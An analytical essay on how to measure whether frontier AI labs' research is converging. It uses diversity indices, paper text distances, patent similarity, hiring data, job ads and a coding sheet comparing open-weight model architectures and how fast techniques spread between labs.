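The old keywords are as common as before and four rare ones have been added, so the field has become more diverse. The effective number (1/HHI) rises, but the Gini coefficient also rises, as if the field had narrowed. If the four new keywords later disappeared, the Gini coefficient would drop back to 0.

Something like this could have happened in computer science, because more rare terms will turn up as the number of papers grows each year. Lu and colleagues checked that the rise after 2017 also appears with 5 or 15 keywords per paper, but they didn't draw equal samples from each year. However, the number of papers grew for decades before 2017 and the coefficient didn't change, so growth alone probably doesn't explain the rise.

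The starting Gini of 0.26 is also oddly low, since word counts are usually far more unequal. This may be because most of the keywords appear in only one or two papers, in which case rare words and spelling variants would strongly influence the result.

The same study also suggests that variety grew. Lu and colleagues counted the "ideas" in use, defining an idea as a noun that appeared in at least ten papers two years in a row. After each breakthrough, the count rose towards a higher ceiling than before, although it later fell short of that ceiling. Computer science may therefore have gained ideas while its attention became less evenly spread across them. But the ten-paper threshold is also easier to reach when there are more papers.

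Their figures on researchers changing fields need similar care. Of 918,862 recorded changes, 53.8% ended in AI, but a large share is less surprising when the study has only three fields: AI, systems and theory. The study also assigns each author to the field of most of their papers that year, so someone who works in two fields may seem to move back and forth.

Still, the figure shows a net movement into AI. If 53.8% of changes ended in AI, at most 46.2% can have started there, so AI had a net gain of at least 70,000 changes. AI's share of computer science papers also rose from 40% in 2017 to over 55% in 2025.

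These results don't show whether AI research itself became more uniform. The AI category includes topics as different as reinforcement learning, fuzzy logic and QR codes, so a researcher who switched from symbolic reasoning to language models would not count as having moved. The frontier labs' papers are also only a tiny fraction of the 7.18 million papers.

### Distances between papers

Bekkerman, Li and colleagues use a measure that avoids some of these problems in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026). They took the full text of about 440,000 computer science papers from 2015 to 2025 and represented each paper by how often it used various scientific terms. For each year, they drew 100,000 random pairs of papers and averaged the Jensen-Shannon distance between them. Growth in the number of papers doesn't by itself affect this average, because the average doesn't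 depend on how many rare terms the whole corpus contains.

The average distance between two computer science papers fell by 0.016 over the decade. That drop is small on a scale from 0 to 1, but two random papers share so few terms that the distance is always close to 1. By comparison, the average distance hardly changed in mathematics and physics. The decline in computer science was nearly linear, though somewhat slower after 2022, with no detectable break in 2017. This looks inconsistent with Lu and colleagues' finding that 2017 was a turning point, but Bekkerman and colleagues' data are a weak test of that finding because they start only in 2015.

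Both studies found that computer science has narrowed, and the growth of AI could account for much of that. If 40% of papers are about AI, 16% of random pairs will consist of two AI papers. If AI's share grows to 55%, that rises to 30%. Two AI papers are likely to be more alike than an AI paper and one on databases, so the average distance between papers can fall even if AI research itself is as varied as ever.

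Standard wording can also make papers look alike. Health science papers seemed to converge quickly after 2022, but most of the effect disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 stock phrases, many about copyright, funding and ethics approval. They didn't remove such phrases from the computer science papers, where the name of one AI conference, Neural Information Processing Systems, rose from the 107th most common term in 2015 to the 15th in 2025. Reference lists nearly doubled in length over the same period, so some of the convergence may come from papers citing the same conferences.

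### Surges of topics at AI conferences

*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) covers only AI, using 80,814 papers from five leading conferences between 2017 and 2025. Until 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model". In 2025, 3,720 papers did, nearly one in five of that year's total. Papers on diffusion models, which generate images and other data by gradually removing noise, increased from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025. The number of reinforcement learning papers grew almost ninefold from 2017 to 2025, but the conferences grew nearly as much, so the topic's share of papers barely changed, from 5.6% to 6.1%.

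Khanbayov and Kurban conclude that research is consolidating around fewer themes, most clearly at ACL, a conference on language technology. But new specialities have also appeared within those themes. The keyword "retrieval-augmented generation", which means having a model look up documents before it answers, appeared on one paper in 2023 and 97 in 2025. The field has become more concentrated if "language models" is counted as one topic, but it may not have if each speciality is counted separately.

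Their labels are not ready to use in a diversity index, either. Among their most popular topics, "large language model" ranks first and "large language models" ranks second. An index that treats different labels as unrelated would count these as two kinds of research.

### Topics are not methods

Topic diversity can rise while methods become more alike, and this probably happened after 2012. Klinger and colleagues found that AI research broadened in those years, as measured by their topic indices, and they connect this to deep learning being applied in more settings. Meanwhile, topics associated with the older symbolic methods lost ground. Someone looking only at the topic indices would have missed that researchers were adopting a single family of methods.

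Topic lists also mix methods with uses. Klinger and colleagues' topics include recurrent neural networks, which are a method, and patients and healthcare, which are an application. A lab that starts using its existing models on medical records will therefore score as more diverse. Khanbayov and Kurban note that authors at ACL tend to choose keywords that describe the task, while authors at ICML, a general machine learning conference, prefer ones that describe the method. So two labs with identical methods could appear to have little in common if they publish at different conferences.

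Topic counts barely show some of the differences that matter most. For example, state space models are an alternative to the transformer that process long texts without comparing every pair of words. If one frontier lab built its main model this way, that would be a major difference in method. But only 42 of the 19,800 papers at the five conferences in 2025 had "state space model" as a keyword, so removing them would hardly change a topic index.

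Extracting the methods themselves would be better. In *Thinking Like a Scientist?*, Carlon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) did this for 1,000 recent computer science papers. They recorded features of each paper's experiments, such as the AI models used, their providers, the type of task the data involved and the type of metric used to measure success, and sorted these features into a common classification. Then they gave the papers' research questions to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, asked each model how to study them, and classified the suggestions the same way.

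The AI systems suggested a far narrower range of methods than the papers used. The effective number of models was 1,232 in the papers and between 59 and 96 in the suggestions. The three systems' choices also generally resembled each other more than they resembled the papers' choices.

The study compares people with AI systems, but the same procedure could compare the papers of two labs. The features would need to change, because the models and metrics in an experiment reveal little about how a lab trains its own models. More useful features would be the type of attention, the sources of training data and how the lab rewards good answers.

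The figure of 1,232 is larger than the number of papers, which is possible because a paper can use several models and many models appear only once. Slightly different versions of one model may also count as separate methods, so the classification problem from the previous section remains.

### Whom company-funded papers cite

Citations could show whether companies draw mainly on each other's work. Gnewuch and colleagues examined 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences between 1998 and 2022 and used the acknowledgements to identify company-funded papers. The share of citations going to other company-funded papers was about 2 percentage points higher in company-funded papers than the average across funding types.

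The paper's full title misleadingly describes this as "greater insularity". Papers with public or non-profit funding, and those with no declared funding, cited their own funding category even more disproportionately. Subject matter may also explain some of the gap, because language and vision research made up 58% of company-funded papers, and researchers mostly cite work in their own area.

Gnewuch and colleagues also found that company-funded papers cite newer work. References in these papers were 4.79 years old on average, compared with 5.03 years for papers without declared funding, a difference of about three months.

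These results are based on who funded each paper, so they don't quite describe the labs. A university paper supported by a Google grant counts as company-funded, but a paper written entirely inside a company may not count, because it may not acknowledge a funder. NeurIPS, the largest of the conferences in Khanbayov and Kurban's study, is missing because the database didn't include it. Even strong insularity among companies would not show that any two of them rely on the same work. Showing that would require comparing their reference lists, as described above.

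Company research may have an outsized influence on what other researchers do. Klinger and colleagues found that papers with a company author received roughly twice as many citations as other papers, even after adjusting for topic and year. If university researchers follow the companies' lead, the two groups will become more alike, and comparing them will reveal less about how much the companies have narrowed the field.

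### The falling share of company papers

Gnewuch and colleagues found that the share of company-funded papers at the ten conferences they studied rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. They suggest that companies were moving from conferences towards cheaper and faster ways to publish, such as reports on their own websites.

A falling share doesn't have to mean fewer papers. Khanbayov and Kurban's data include four of the ten conferences, and the number of papers accepted at those four rose by about 35% between 2020 and 2022. If all ten grew at that rate, the number of company-funded papers still increased by about 10%. Klinger and colleagues found that the share of AI papers involving the 15 most active companies fell from about a quarter between 2015 and 2019 to almost a fifth in early 2020, but only because everyone else was publishing so much more. Neither study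 covers the years since 2022, when frontier labs had the most to gain from keeping their methods secret.

### How selective publication biases the results

Labs choose what to publish, and their choices can make them look more or less alike than they are. Klinger and colleagues expected companies to withhold mainly applied work, so that including it would make company research look even narrower. That is a plausible guess about breadth, but it doesn't help measure the overlap between labs.

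Suppose two labs have ten projects each, and six are the same at both, so the true overlap is 60%. The table shows what an outsider would see under three publication policies, assuming both labs publish the same shared projects.

| Policy | Shared projects published | Other projects published by each lab | Apparent overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 60% |
| Hide what gives the lab an edge | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 86% |
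| Hide the core methods that both labs use | 2 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 33% |

Both kinds of secrecy are plausible. A lab has a commercial reason to hide an idea its rivals lack. It may also hide the details of its main training method, without knowing that its rivals use the same one, while letting researchers publish side projects that will never reach a product.

Larger samples of papers don't remove this bias, because the unpublished projects are not missing at random. Trends in overlap can also be misleading if publication policies change. If both labs in the example switched from the first policy to the second, their apparent overlap would rise from 60% to 86%, and an outsider would report convergence even though neither lab had changed its research.

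## Measuring overlap in patents, hiring and staff moves

One advantage of patents over papers is that examiners sort every patent into the same official list of technology classes, so an analyst doesn't have to invent topics. Economists have used these classes since the 1980s to measure how close two companies' technologies are. The method works well for companies with thousands of patents, but most frontier labs have few or none. Job advertisements and employment records cover more of the labs, but they contain little information about how the labs build their models.

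### Technological proximity

The standard measure comes from the economist Adam Jaffe. One lists the share of each company's patents in every class, treats the two lists as arrows in a space with one dimension per class, and calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

P = Σ xₖyₖ / √(Σ xₖ² × Σ yₖ²)

Here xₖ and yₖ are the shares of companies X and Y in class k. P is 1 if the companies have the same mix of patents and 0 if they have no class in common. In an invented example:

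| Class | Company X | Company Y | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 60% | 40% | 0.24 |
| Language processing | 30% | 10% | 0.03 |
| Image recognition | 10% | 50% | 0.05 |

The products add up to 0.32. The squared shares add up to 0.46 for X and 0.42 for Y, so P = 0.32 / √(0.46 × 0.42) ≈ 0.73.

As with diversity indices, the result depends on how fine the classes are. Suppose all of X's neural network patents are about training methods and all of Y's are about combining several networks. If these count as separate classes, the 0.24 disappears and P drops to 0.18.

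Newer measures compare the text of patents instead of their classes, by turning each text into a list of numbers and taking the cosine between those lists. In *Text matching to measure patent similarity*, Arts, Cassiman and Gomez asked technology experts to check such a measure, and it did better than one based on classes.

But the choice of text model can determine whether patents appear to be growing more or less alike. *Patent Text and Long-Run Innovation Dynamics* (Ganguli, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared the claims of US patents from 1836 to 2023. When measured with GTE, a modern language model, patents issued in the same year have become steadily less alike for a century and a half. An older method, which counts words and gives rare ones more weight, shows them becoming more alike between 1850 and 1950 and then levelling off.

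Ganguli and colleagues trust GTE more because it was better at identifying cases where separate inventors had applied to patent the same thing. Such cases have also become rarer, which supports the downward trend. But even GTE explained only 38% of the variation in how similar ordinary readers judged patents to be.

Oikawa's *Inter-firm Technological Proximity and Knowledge Spillovers* found that the average proximity of US companies rose over three decades. This doesn't necessarily contradict Ganguli and colleagues. Individual inventions can grow further apart while companies grow closer, if each company spreads its work over more of the same patent classes.

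### Two applications to AI

In *Open Sourcing GPTs*, Habibi (2025) used patent classes to estimate which companies could use large language models in their research. The data covered nearly 1.25 million US applications from 2019 to 2023, by about 24,000 applicants. To compare language models with these companies, Habibi pooled the language-processing patents that cite the original transformer paper, as if a single company had filed them. A company counted as compatible with language models if its cosine similarity to this pool was above 0.7.

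Google (0.75), Microsoft (0.73) and IBM (0.76) passed. Meta scored only 0.58, even though its Llama models were among the most widely used open-weight models. Grammarly, which makes a writing assistant, scored highest. The measure compares a company's whole portfolio with language-model patents, so a company that also patents many other things gets a low score however advanced its language models are.

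Two companies that pass the test may also have no patent classes in common. Suppose half of a technology's patents are in class A and half in class B. A company with patents only in A and another with patents only in B each have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the technology, but their similarity with each other is 0. Habibi found that the compatible companies' portfolios varied widely.

In *AI Patents in the United States and China*, Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared countries instead of companies. They trained a language model to recognise AI patents and sort them into subfields, then applied it to patents granted up to 2023. AI's share of all patents rose from 15% in 2014 to 21.2% in 2023 in the US, and from 3% to 20.5% in China. The mix of subfields was also similar, with planning the largest in both countries. Language processing was an exception. US patents in this subfield increased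 until 2020 and then declined somewhat, while Chinese patents rose sharply only after 2020.

Fang and colleagues also found that Chinese AI patents are worded much more like US AI patents than other Chinese patents are. They used this result to check their classifier. It is weak evidence that the two countries use the same methods, because a model that learned to recognise US AI patents by their text will select Chinese patents with similar text.

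Methods could also differ greatly despite the similar mix of subfields, since "machine learning" is a single subfield. The comparison is weak evidence about frontier labs, because large established companies such as IBM, Microsoft, Google and Amazon dominate AI patenting in the US.

### Why the method nearly fails for frontier labs

The table shows AI patent applications for 2025 from IFI CLAIMS's *Inventing AI* (2026), an analysis by a patent data company.

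| Company | US | Worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 671 | 1,672 |
| OpenAI | 27 | 35 |
| Anthropic | 7 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0 | 0 |

DeepSeek and xAI have no proximity score because the formula divides zero by zero for them. Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* quotes an IFI CLAIMS manager as saying that some companies rely more on trade secrets. Google has many patents, but its total covers all of the company's AI work and doesn't separate out the team that builds its frontier models.

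Seven patents are far too few for a reliable cosine. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic had the same mix of research, spread equally over five classes, with each patent in one class. The true cosine would be 1, but the cosine measured from random samples of 27 and 7 patents would average only about 0.76. If each lab had seven patents, it would average 0.66, below Habibi's cut-off.

*Close to You?* (Benner and Waldfogel, 2007) tested this problem on Kodak and Canon. Each company had thousands of patents, so the true distance between them was known to be 0.329, on a scale where 0 means identical portfolios. Patents belong to about four classes on average, so seven patents provide about 28 class listings. When Benner and Waldfogel drew 25 random listings from each company, and repeated this 500 times, the distance averaged 0.403, and 90% of the results fell between 0.265 and 0.560. Seven real patents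 would probably give an even less accurate estimate, because the classes listed on one patent tend to be related and so provide less information than separate random draws.

Shared citations are even more sensitive to sample size. In samples of 25 patents from each company, Canon's patents cited on average only 0.1% of the patents that Kodak's cited. In samples of 5,000 each, the figure was 8.8%. Two labs with few patents will therefore seem to draw on different earlier work even if they don't.

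Benner and Waldfogel recommend using every class listed on a patent, combining several years of data, or using broader classes. Combining years would hardly help here, since IFI CLAIMS found fewer than five OpenAI patents about two years earlier. Broader classes reduce the bias but hide the differences in method that matter.

The patents also tend not to cover methods. According to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, OpenAI's patents are about product features such as code generation, image generation and text editing, not the underlying model architectures. Partial exceptions mentioned by IFI CLAIMS include an Anthropic application about training agents to automate tasks and an OpenAI application about a system that uses chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before answering. There are so few patents that reading them is more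 informative than calculating cosine similarity.

Even a lab that patented everything would reveal its methods late. Patent offices typically publish applications 18 months after filing, so in December 2026 the newest filings outsiders can expect to see date from about June 2025. The lag also makes IFI CLAIMS's 2025 figures hard to interpret. When IFI CLAIMS published them in mid-2026, most applications filed during 2025 would normally still have been secret, so the figures must either be incomplete or include applications that became public in 2025 but describe older work.

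### What patents show about the whole industry

Patents are more useful for following broad changes in technology. WIPO sorted generative AI patents by the type of model they describe, counting all the filings for one invention in different countries as a single patent family.

| Model type | Published in 2023 | Published in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Large language models | 881 | 14,100 |
| Generative adversarial networks | 2,370 | 5,245 |
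| Diffusion models | 441 | 4,000 |
| Variational autoencoders | 562 | 2,370 |
| Autoregressive models | 126 | 557 |

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) train one network to produce convincing images or other data and a second network to detect the fakes. GANs were the largest patent category in 2023, but by 2025 language models had nearly three times as many new patents as GANs. Language models did not necessarily replace GANs, because the two mostly do different jobs. Diffusion models are a closer rival, since both they and GANs are widely used to make images. The number of new GAN patents for each new diffusion model patent fell from about five in 2023 to 1.3 in 2025.

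The patents haven't become more concentrated overall. The effective number of model types (1/HHI) is 2.8 in both years, because language models now have almost the same share that GANs had before. WIPO points out that language models are autoregressive, meaning they generate each word from the ones before it. If language models and autoregressive models are counted as one category, the effective number falls slightly between the two years, from 2.7 to 2.6.

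These numbers leave out at least 30% of the 37,808 generative AI patent families that WIPO found were published in 2025. Those families don't fit any of the five types, often because the patent describes a use and not a model. One company can also have a large effect on the totals. SoftBank filed nearly 3,000 patents in 2023, which were published in 2025 and made up about 8% of that year's total.

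The counts can't be used to compare labs, either. Inventors in China account for about three quarters of the families published in 2024 and 2025, and the largest patent owners include an insurer, Ping An, and an electricity company, State Grid. OpenAI had just 35 filings by late 2025. The frontier labs all build large language models, so even if they patented heavily, most of their patents would fall into the same category regardless of how differently they design and train those models.

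### Researchers who change employers

Researchers take knowledge with them when they move, so frequent moves between labs could make the labs' methods more alike. A good study would count moves between each pair of labs, separate pretraining specialists from other staff, and check whether the labs' methods became more similar afterwards. No such study appears to exist for today's frontier labs.

The best available counts of staff moves are several years old and cover more than frontier labs. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tracks AI workers who changed companies between 2010 and 2022, using a database of about 535 million employment records. The top 10% of companies by hiring received 73% of these workers in 2022, up from 56% in 2010.

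Li and colleagues' data show AI hiring becoming more concentrated, but they cover companies of every kind. The ten most central US companies included Walmart and General Motors. The study identified AI jobs from keywords in job titles and descriptions, which don't show what methods people used. The data also end before most of the growth of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Staff moves can also make methods more diverse. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes frontier AI development as "deeply insular", with leading researchers circulating among a few organisations. But it cites Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs to pursue an alternative to scaling up transformers. A count of moves would not distinguish researchers who leave to copy a method from those who leave to pursue a different one.

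### Job advertisements

Job advertisements are much more current than patents and can reveal research plans before a lab publishes anything. In March 2026, *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) examined open roles at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Research made up only 7% of the roles at OpenAI and 12% at Anthropic. OpenAI's 21 roles in chip development were 3% of its total, which implies about 700 open roles, about 50 of them in research.

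Some of the ads do concern methods. Anthropic was hiring people to build realistic, long-running tasks for training agents, while OpenAI wanted researchers to develop reinforcement learning with simulators, artificial feedback and self-play, in which a model learns by competing or interacting with copies of itself. This may reflect different priorities in post-training, but both labs could be using both approaches, each advertising only for the one where it is short of staff.

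Other differences in hiring are less relevant. xAI advertised 27 roles to produce or label training data, while the other three labs had no dedicated roles of this kind. But those labs also use human labellers, and tend to outsource the work or advertise it less visibly. A difference in who employs the labellers need not affect how the models learn.

Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, recorded which of eight areas, such as coding, robotics and speech, appeared in ads from six Chinese companies. Alibaba was hiring in all eight and ByteDance in seven, compared with three for Moonshot and two for DeepSeek. Wu and colleagues conclude that big platform companies pursue a wider range of research than start-ups do.

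That is plausible, but a company with more ads has more chances to mention each area, and only 47 of the 1,604 ads were DeepSeek's. Also, most of the eight areas are uses of AI rather than methods. Z.ai's X-Lab, a research unit that explores new model architectures, is a more direct clue, although its existence doesn't show which designs it is testing or whether any will reach a product.

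## Coding the design choices that labs disclose

Papers, patents and job advertisements give only indirect evidence of how a lab builds its models. Developers of open-weight models publish much more, because other people need the design to run the model. An analyst can record the details in a coding sheet with a row for each model and a column for each design choice, then count how often two models have the same entry. Large open-weight models use sparse networks, but the attention designs of two leading developers have become less similar since 2025.

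### Building the sheet

Labs disclose their design choices in three kinds of document. An open-weight model normally comes with a configuration file, which lists the settings that software needs to run the model, such as the number of layers. A model card summarises the model in a page or two. A technical report is a longer paper, and often the only place where the developer describes the training.

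| Feature | What to record |
|---|---|
| Attention type | How the model uses earlier tokens, and what it stores about them |
| Dense or mixture of experts | Whether each token uses the whole network, or a router sends it to a few subnetworks called experts |
| Sparsity | The share of the model's parameters that each token uses |
| Position encoding | How the model keeps track of word order, most often by rotating vectors according to their position (rotary encoding) |
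| Optimiser | The rule that turns the model's errors into changes to its parameters, such as AdamW or the newer Muon |
| Training tokens | How much text and other data the model processed in pretraining |
| Reinforcement learning algorithm | How post-training turns rewards into changes to the parameters |
| Data sources | Where the training data came from, and how the developer filtered it |

Configuration files are usually the best source for architecture, but they can disagree with other documents. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* summarises the designs of dozens of recent models. For one of them, the developer reports a context length (the longest text the model can handle) of 1 million tokens, while the configuration file gives 262,144. Another file lists attention and expert layers separately, for a total of 80 layers where most people would count 40. It therefore helps to note the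 source and date of every entry, and to have a second person code some of the models independently.

Each row should also be a model that its developer pretrained. Raschka includes versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 that other companies fine-tuned without changing the architecture. Counting these as the work of separate labs would make the field look more uniform than it is.

### Eight open-weight models

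The entries below come from Raschka, SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* (for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b), and the developers' documents (for DeepSeek and Kimi). All eight models are mixtures of experts.

| Model | Release | Main way to handle long text | Stored data | Active share | Position encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Apr 2026 | Compress and select | Latent | 3.1% | Rotary |
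| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Jul 2026 | Linear | Latent | 3.7% | None |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | Feb 2026 | Select | Latent | 5.4% | |
| Qwen3.5-397B (Alibaba) | Feb 2026 | Linear | Grouped | 4.3% | Rotary |
| Mistral's 1-trillion-parameter model | Oct 2026 | Select | Latent | 5.2% | Mixed |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | Aug 2025 | Sliding window | Grouped | 4.4% | Rotary |
| Meta's 816-billion-parameter model | Oct 2026 | Sliding window | Grouped | 5.1% | Mixed |
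| Nemotron 3 Ultra (NVIDIA) | Jun 2026 | Linear | Grouped | 10% | None |

"Stored data" means the keys and values that a model keeps for earlier tokens so it doesn't have to process them again. Latent attention saves memory by storing a compressed version, while grouped attention has several parts of a layer share the same keys and values. "Mixed" means some layers use rotary encoding, or a variant of it, and others use none.

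*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that alternates between two kinds of layer. In the first, the model merges every 4 tokens into one entry, scores the entries for relevance and attends only to the top 1,024. In the second, it merges every 128 tokens into one entry and attends to all the entries. For a prompt of about a million tokens, the first kind of layer selects its 1,024 entries from about 262,000, and the second attends to about 8,200. Both also attend directly to the last 128 tokens.

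According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card, 69 of the model's 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention. These layers keep a fixed-size summary, so the work per token doesn't grow with the length of the text. The other 24 layers attend to the whole text. Nemotron 3 Ultra has 48 layers of Mamba-2, a state space model, and only 12 attention layers.

Labs agree more about experts. In late 2025, *LLM Architecture Evolution* (2025) reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot used hundreds of small experts, while OpenAI's gpt-oss and Meta's Llama 4 used a few large ones. Meta's newer model sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, so Meta seems to have switched to many small ones.

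### What developers say about training

DeepSeek and Moonshot describe much the same post-training. DeepSeek first trains separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, using GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm that compares several answers to the same question and reinforces the better ones. It then distils the specialists into one model. Moonshot trained nine specialists for Kimi K3 and then distilled them into one model, according to *Kimi K3*, a set of notes by Diogenes / Oratis on Moonshot's technical report. *GLM-5* (2026) describes asynchronous algorithms that Z.ai developed to let its model learn continuously from long tasks.

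A column for the algorithm may miss the most important changes. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report on a later DeepSeek model, states that post-training used no new algorithm and that all substantive changes were to the data pipeline. The earlier and later models would get the same entry, even though the later one was trained on many more automatically generated tasks.

Token counts are easy to record but hard to compare. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens and V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion, including images. Moonshot trained *Kimi K2* (2025) on 15.5 trillion tokens, then on about 15 trillion more text and image tokens to produce *Kimi K2.5* (2026). K2.5 could be coded as a 15-trillion or a 30-trillion-token model, depending on the coding rule.

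Descriptions of data sources are usually too vague to compare. DeepSeek lists web pages, mathematics, code and long documents such as scientific papers, and filters out mass-produced web text. Two labs could both fit that description yet share few documents. Raschka's gallery includes a rare exception, a German-English model with a fully documented data mixture. Its developers reused the design of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano unchanged, so the two models would match on every architectural feature despite their different data.

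### The closed flagships

The same sheet has far fewer entries for the closed labs. In 2025, Google described Gemini 2.5 as a sparse mixture of experts. OpenAI has said since 2024 that its reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. Anthropic has listed broad types of training data, such as public web pages and data from contractors. These statements don't include an exact attention design, a sparsity figure or a token count.

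Coders should not copy entries from an older model to its successor, because designs can change completely between versions. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that Kimi K3's predecessor used traditional attention in every layer. Epoch AI's timing tests suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 handle long prompts differently, but this is an inference and belongs in a separate column from disclosures. The sheet should also distinguish between "not disclosed" and "not checked", since an empty cell may only mean that nobody has looked.

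### Simple matching

The simplest similarity score for two models is the fraction of features on which their entries match, counting only features for which both have an entry. The table applies this score to ten features of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3. Some of the Kimi entries come from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announcement.

| Feature | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Kimi K3 | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
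| Network type | Mixture of experts | Mixture of experts | Yes |
| Experts that every token uses | Yes (1) | Yes (2) | Yes |
| Optimiser | Muon | Muon, applied per attention head | Yes |
| Post-training | Specialists, then distillation | Specialists, then distillation | Yes |
| Precision of expert weights | 4-bit | 4-bit | Yes |
| Attention | Compress and select | Linear, with some full layers | No |
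| Position encoding | Rotary | None | No |
| Connections between layers | Several parallel streams | Attention to earlier layers | No |
| Activation function | SwiGLU | SiTU-GLU | No |
| Balancing work among experts | Adjust after each step | Set from router scores | No |

The score is 5/10, or 0.50. If the analyst instead records the exact number of shared experts and the exact version of Muon, which would also be correct, two matches disappear and the score drops to 0.30.

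The choice of features affects the similarity score just as much. Suppose two models agree on 7 of 10 features, for a score of 0.70. If the analyst adds 10 features that every current language model shares, such as generating text one token at a time, the score rises to 17/20, or 0.85, although the models are no more alike.

The eight models show this effect with real data. They can be compared on four features: network type, main method of handling long text, stored data and position encoding. ("Select" and "compress and select" count as the same here.) The average similarity score across the 28 pairs is 0.50. But all eight models are mixtures of experts, so network type doesn't distinguish them. Without that feature, the average falls to 0.32.

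Individual scores can also be misleading. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5 score a perfect 1.00 with each other, partly because GLM-5 has no entry for position encoding and partly because the sheet doesn't record DeepSeek's extra compression. Kimi K3 scores 0.75 with Nemotron 3 Ultra and 0.25 with gpt-oss-120b.

Adding rare techniques inflates the score as well. If ten new columns record whether a model uses various obscure methods, and neither model uses any of them, simple matching counts ten agreements. The Jaccard coefficient avoids this by leaving out features that neither model has. It suits yes-or-no lists of techniques, but not features such as the optimiser, where every model has an entry.

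Some features also depend on each other. Kimi K3's linear layers encode word order, so its other layers don't need position encoding, according to *Kimi K3*, a summary of Moonshot's technical report. Treating attention and position encoding as separate features therefore partly counts the same decision twice.

Numerical features such as sparsity are better scored by the size of the difference between models. Simple matching would require dividing the numbers into bands, and with a cut-off at 5%, Mistral's model (5.2%) would match Nemotron 3 Ultra (10%) but not gpt-oss-120b (4.4%).

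### Measuring how fast techniques spread

A coding sheet with dates can also show how quickly labs adopt each other's ideas. The adoption lag is the time from the first public description of a technique to another lab's release of a model that uses it.

| Technique | First public description | Later models, with lag |
|---|---|---|
| Latent attention | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | Kimi K2 (14 months), GLM-5 (21 months) |
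| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Sep 2025 | GLM-5 (4.5 months), Tencent (11 months), Mistral (13 months), Kimi K3.1 Pro (13 months) |
| Kimi Delta Attention | Kimi Linear, Oct 2025 | Upstage (9 months), Ling 3.0 Flash (10 months), a newer GLM model (10 months) |

The bibliographies of *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) and *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) give starting dates, to the month, for DeepSeek-V2 and Kimi Linear. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* page gives that model's exact release date. Most release dates for the later models come from Raschka. The lags for latent attention are upper limits, because both companies could have used it earlier in smaller models.

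DeepSeek Sparse Attention, the selection method that DeepSeek-V4 builds on, spread to a rival's flagship model faster than the other design choices. One reason may be that developers can add it to an existing model, whereas most changes to attention require training a new one. DeepSeek introduced it in V3.2 through continued training, with no other change to the architecture, and Kimi K3.1 Pro also gained it after pretraining.

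Moonshot invented this kind of attention, so its own delay is a useful baseline for other labs' delays. It released Kimi K3's weights nine months after the Kimi Linear paper, and the Korean company Upstage released a model with the same kind of attention five days before those weights came out. A nine-month lag may therefore reflect how long it takes to build a large model more than how long it takes to notice a good idea.

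Techniques don't always start at a lab. The bibliography of *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026), for example, traces the Muon optimiser to a 2024 blog post. Moonshot added a fix for unstable training and used the optimiser for Kimi K2 in July 2025. Nine months later, DeepSeek adopted Muon for V4 but replaced Moonshot's fix with a simpler one that its attention design allowed. A yes-or-no column for Muon would not capture this difference.

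The adoption of reasoning trained by reinforcement learning is harder to date. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 without publishing the full method. DeepSeek published its R1 model and a description of its training four months later, in January 2025, but it may have started before it saw OpenAI's results. This kind of data cannot distinguish independent invention from very fast adoption.

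Leaving out labs that never adopt a technique makes diffusion look faster. For DeepSeek Sparse Attention, the four adopters in the table have a median lag of about 12 months. Alibaba and MiniMax have developed their own sparse attention instead. Counting them as labs that still hadn't adopted DeepSeek's design after 14 months raises the median to 13. But if the technique is defined as the general idea of sparse attention rather than DeepSeek's design, both labs are adopters.

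### Deep differences or variations on one design

Eight different attention designs make a field less diverse if they share most of their underlying structure. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka notes that recent models are still structurally similar to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and asks whether developers have been polishing the same foundations. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) places DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 on one main line of development, differing in details such as how they balance work among experts.

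Labs also build on many of the same techniques. A GLM model from August 2026 combines Kimi Delta Attention with DeepSeek's sparse attention and parallel streams between layers. DeepSeek credits OpenAI for two methods it used in V4. One lets attention put little weight on any token, and the other limits extreme values during training. One reading is that the labs are trying different combinations of shared techniques.

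However, some parts are quite unlike the ones they replace. Kimi K3 uses linear attention in three quarters of its layers and has no position encoding. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash splits the network into two halves, so that most of a prompt needs to pass fully through only the first half, and adds 196 billion parameters of lookup memory. GLM-5.4, from November 2026, runs its middle 28 layers twice.

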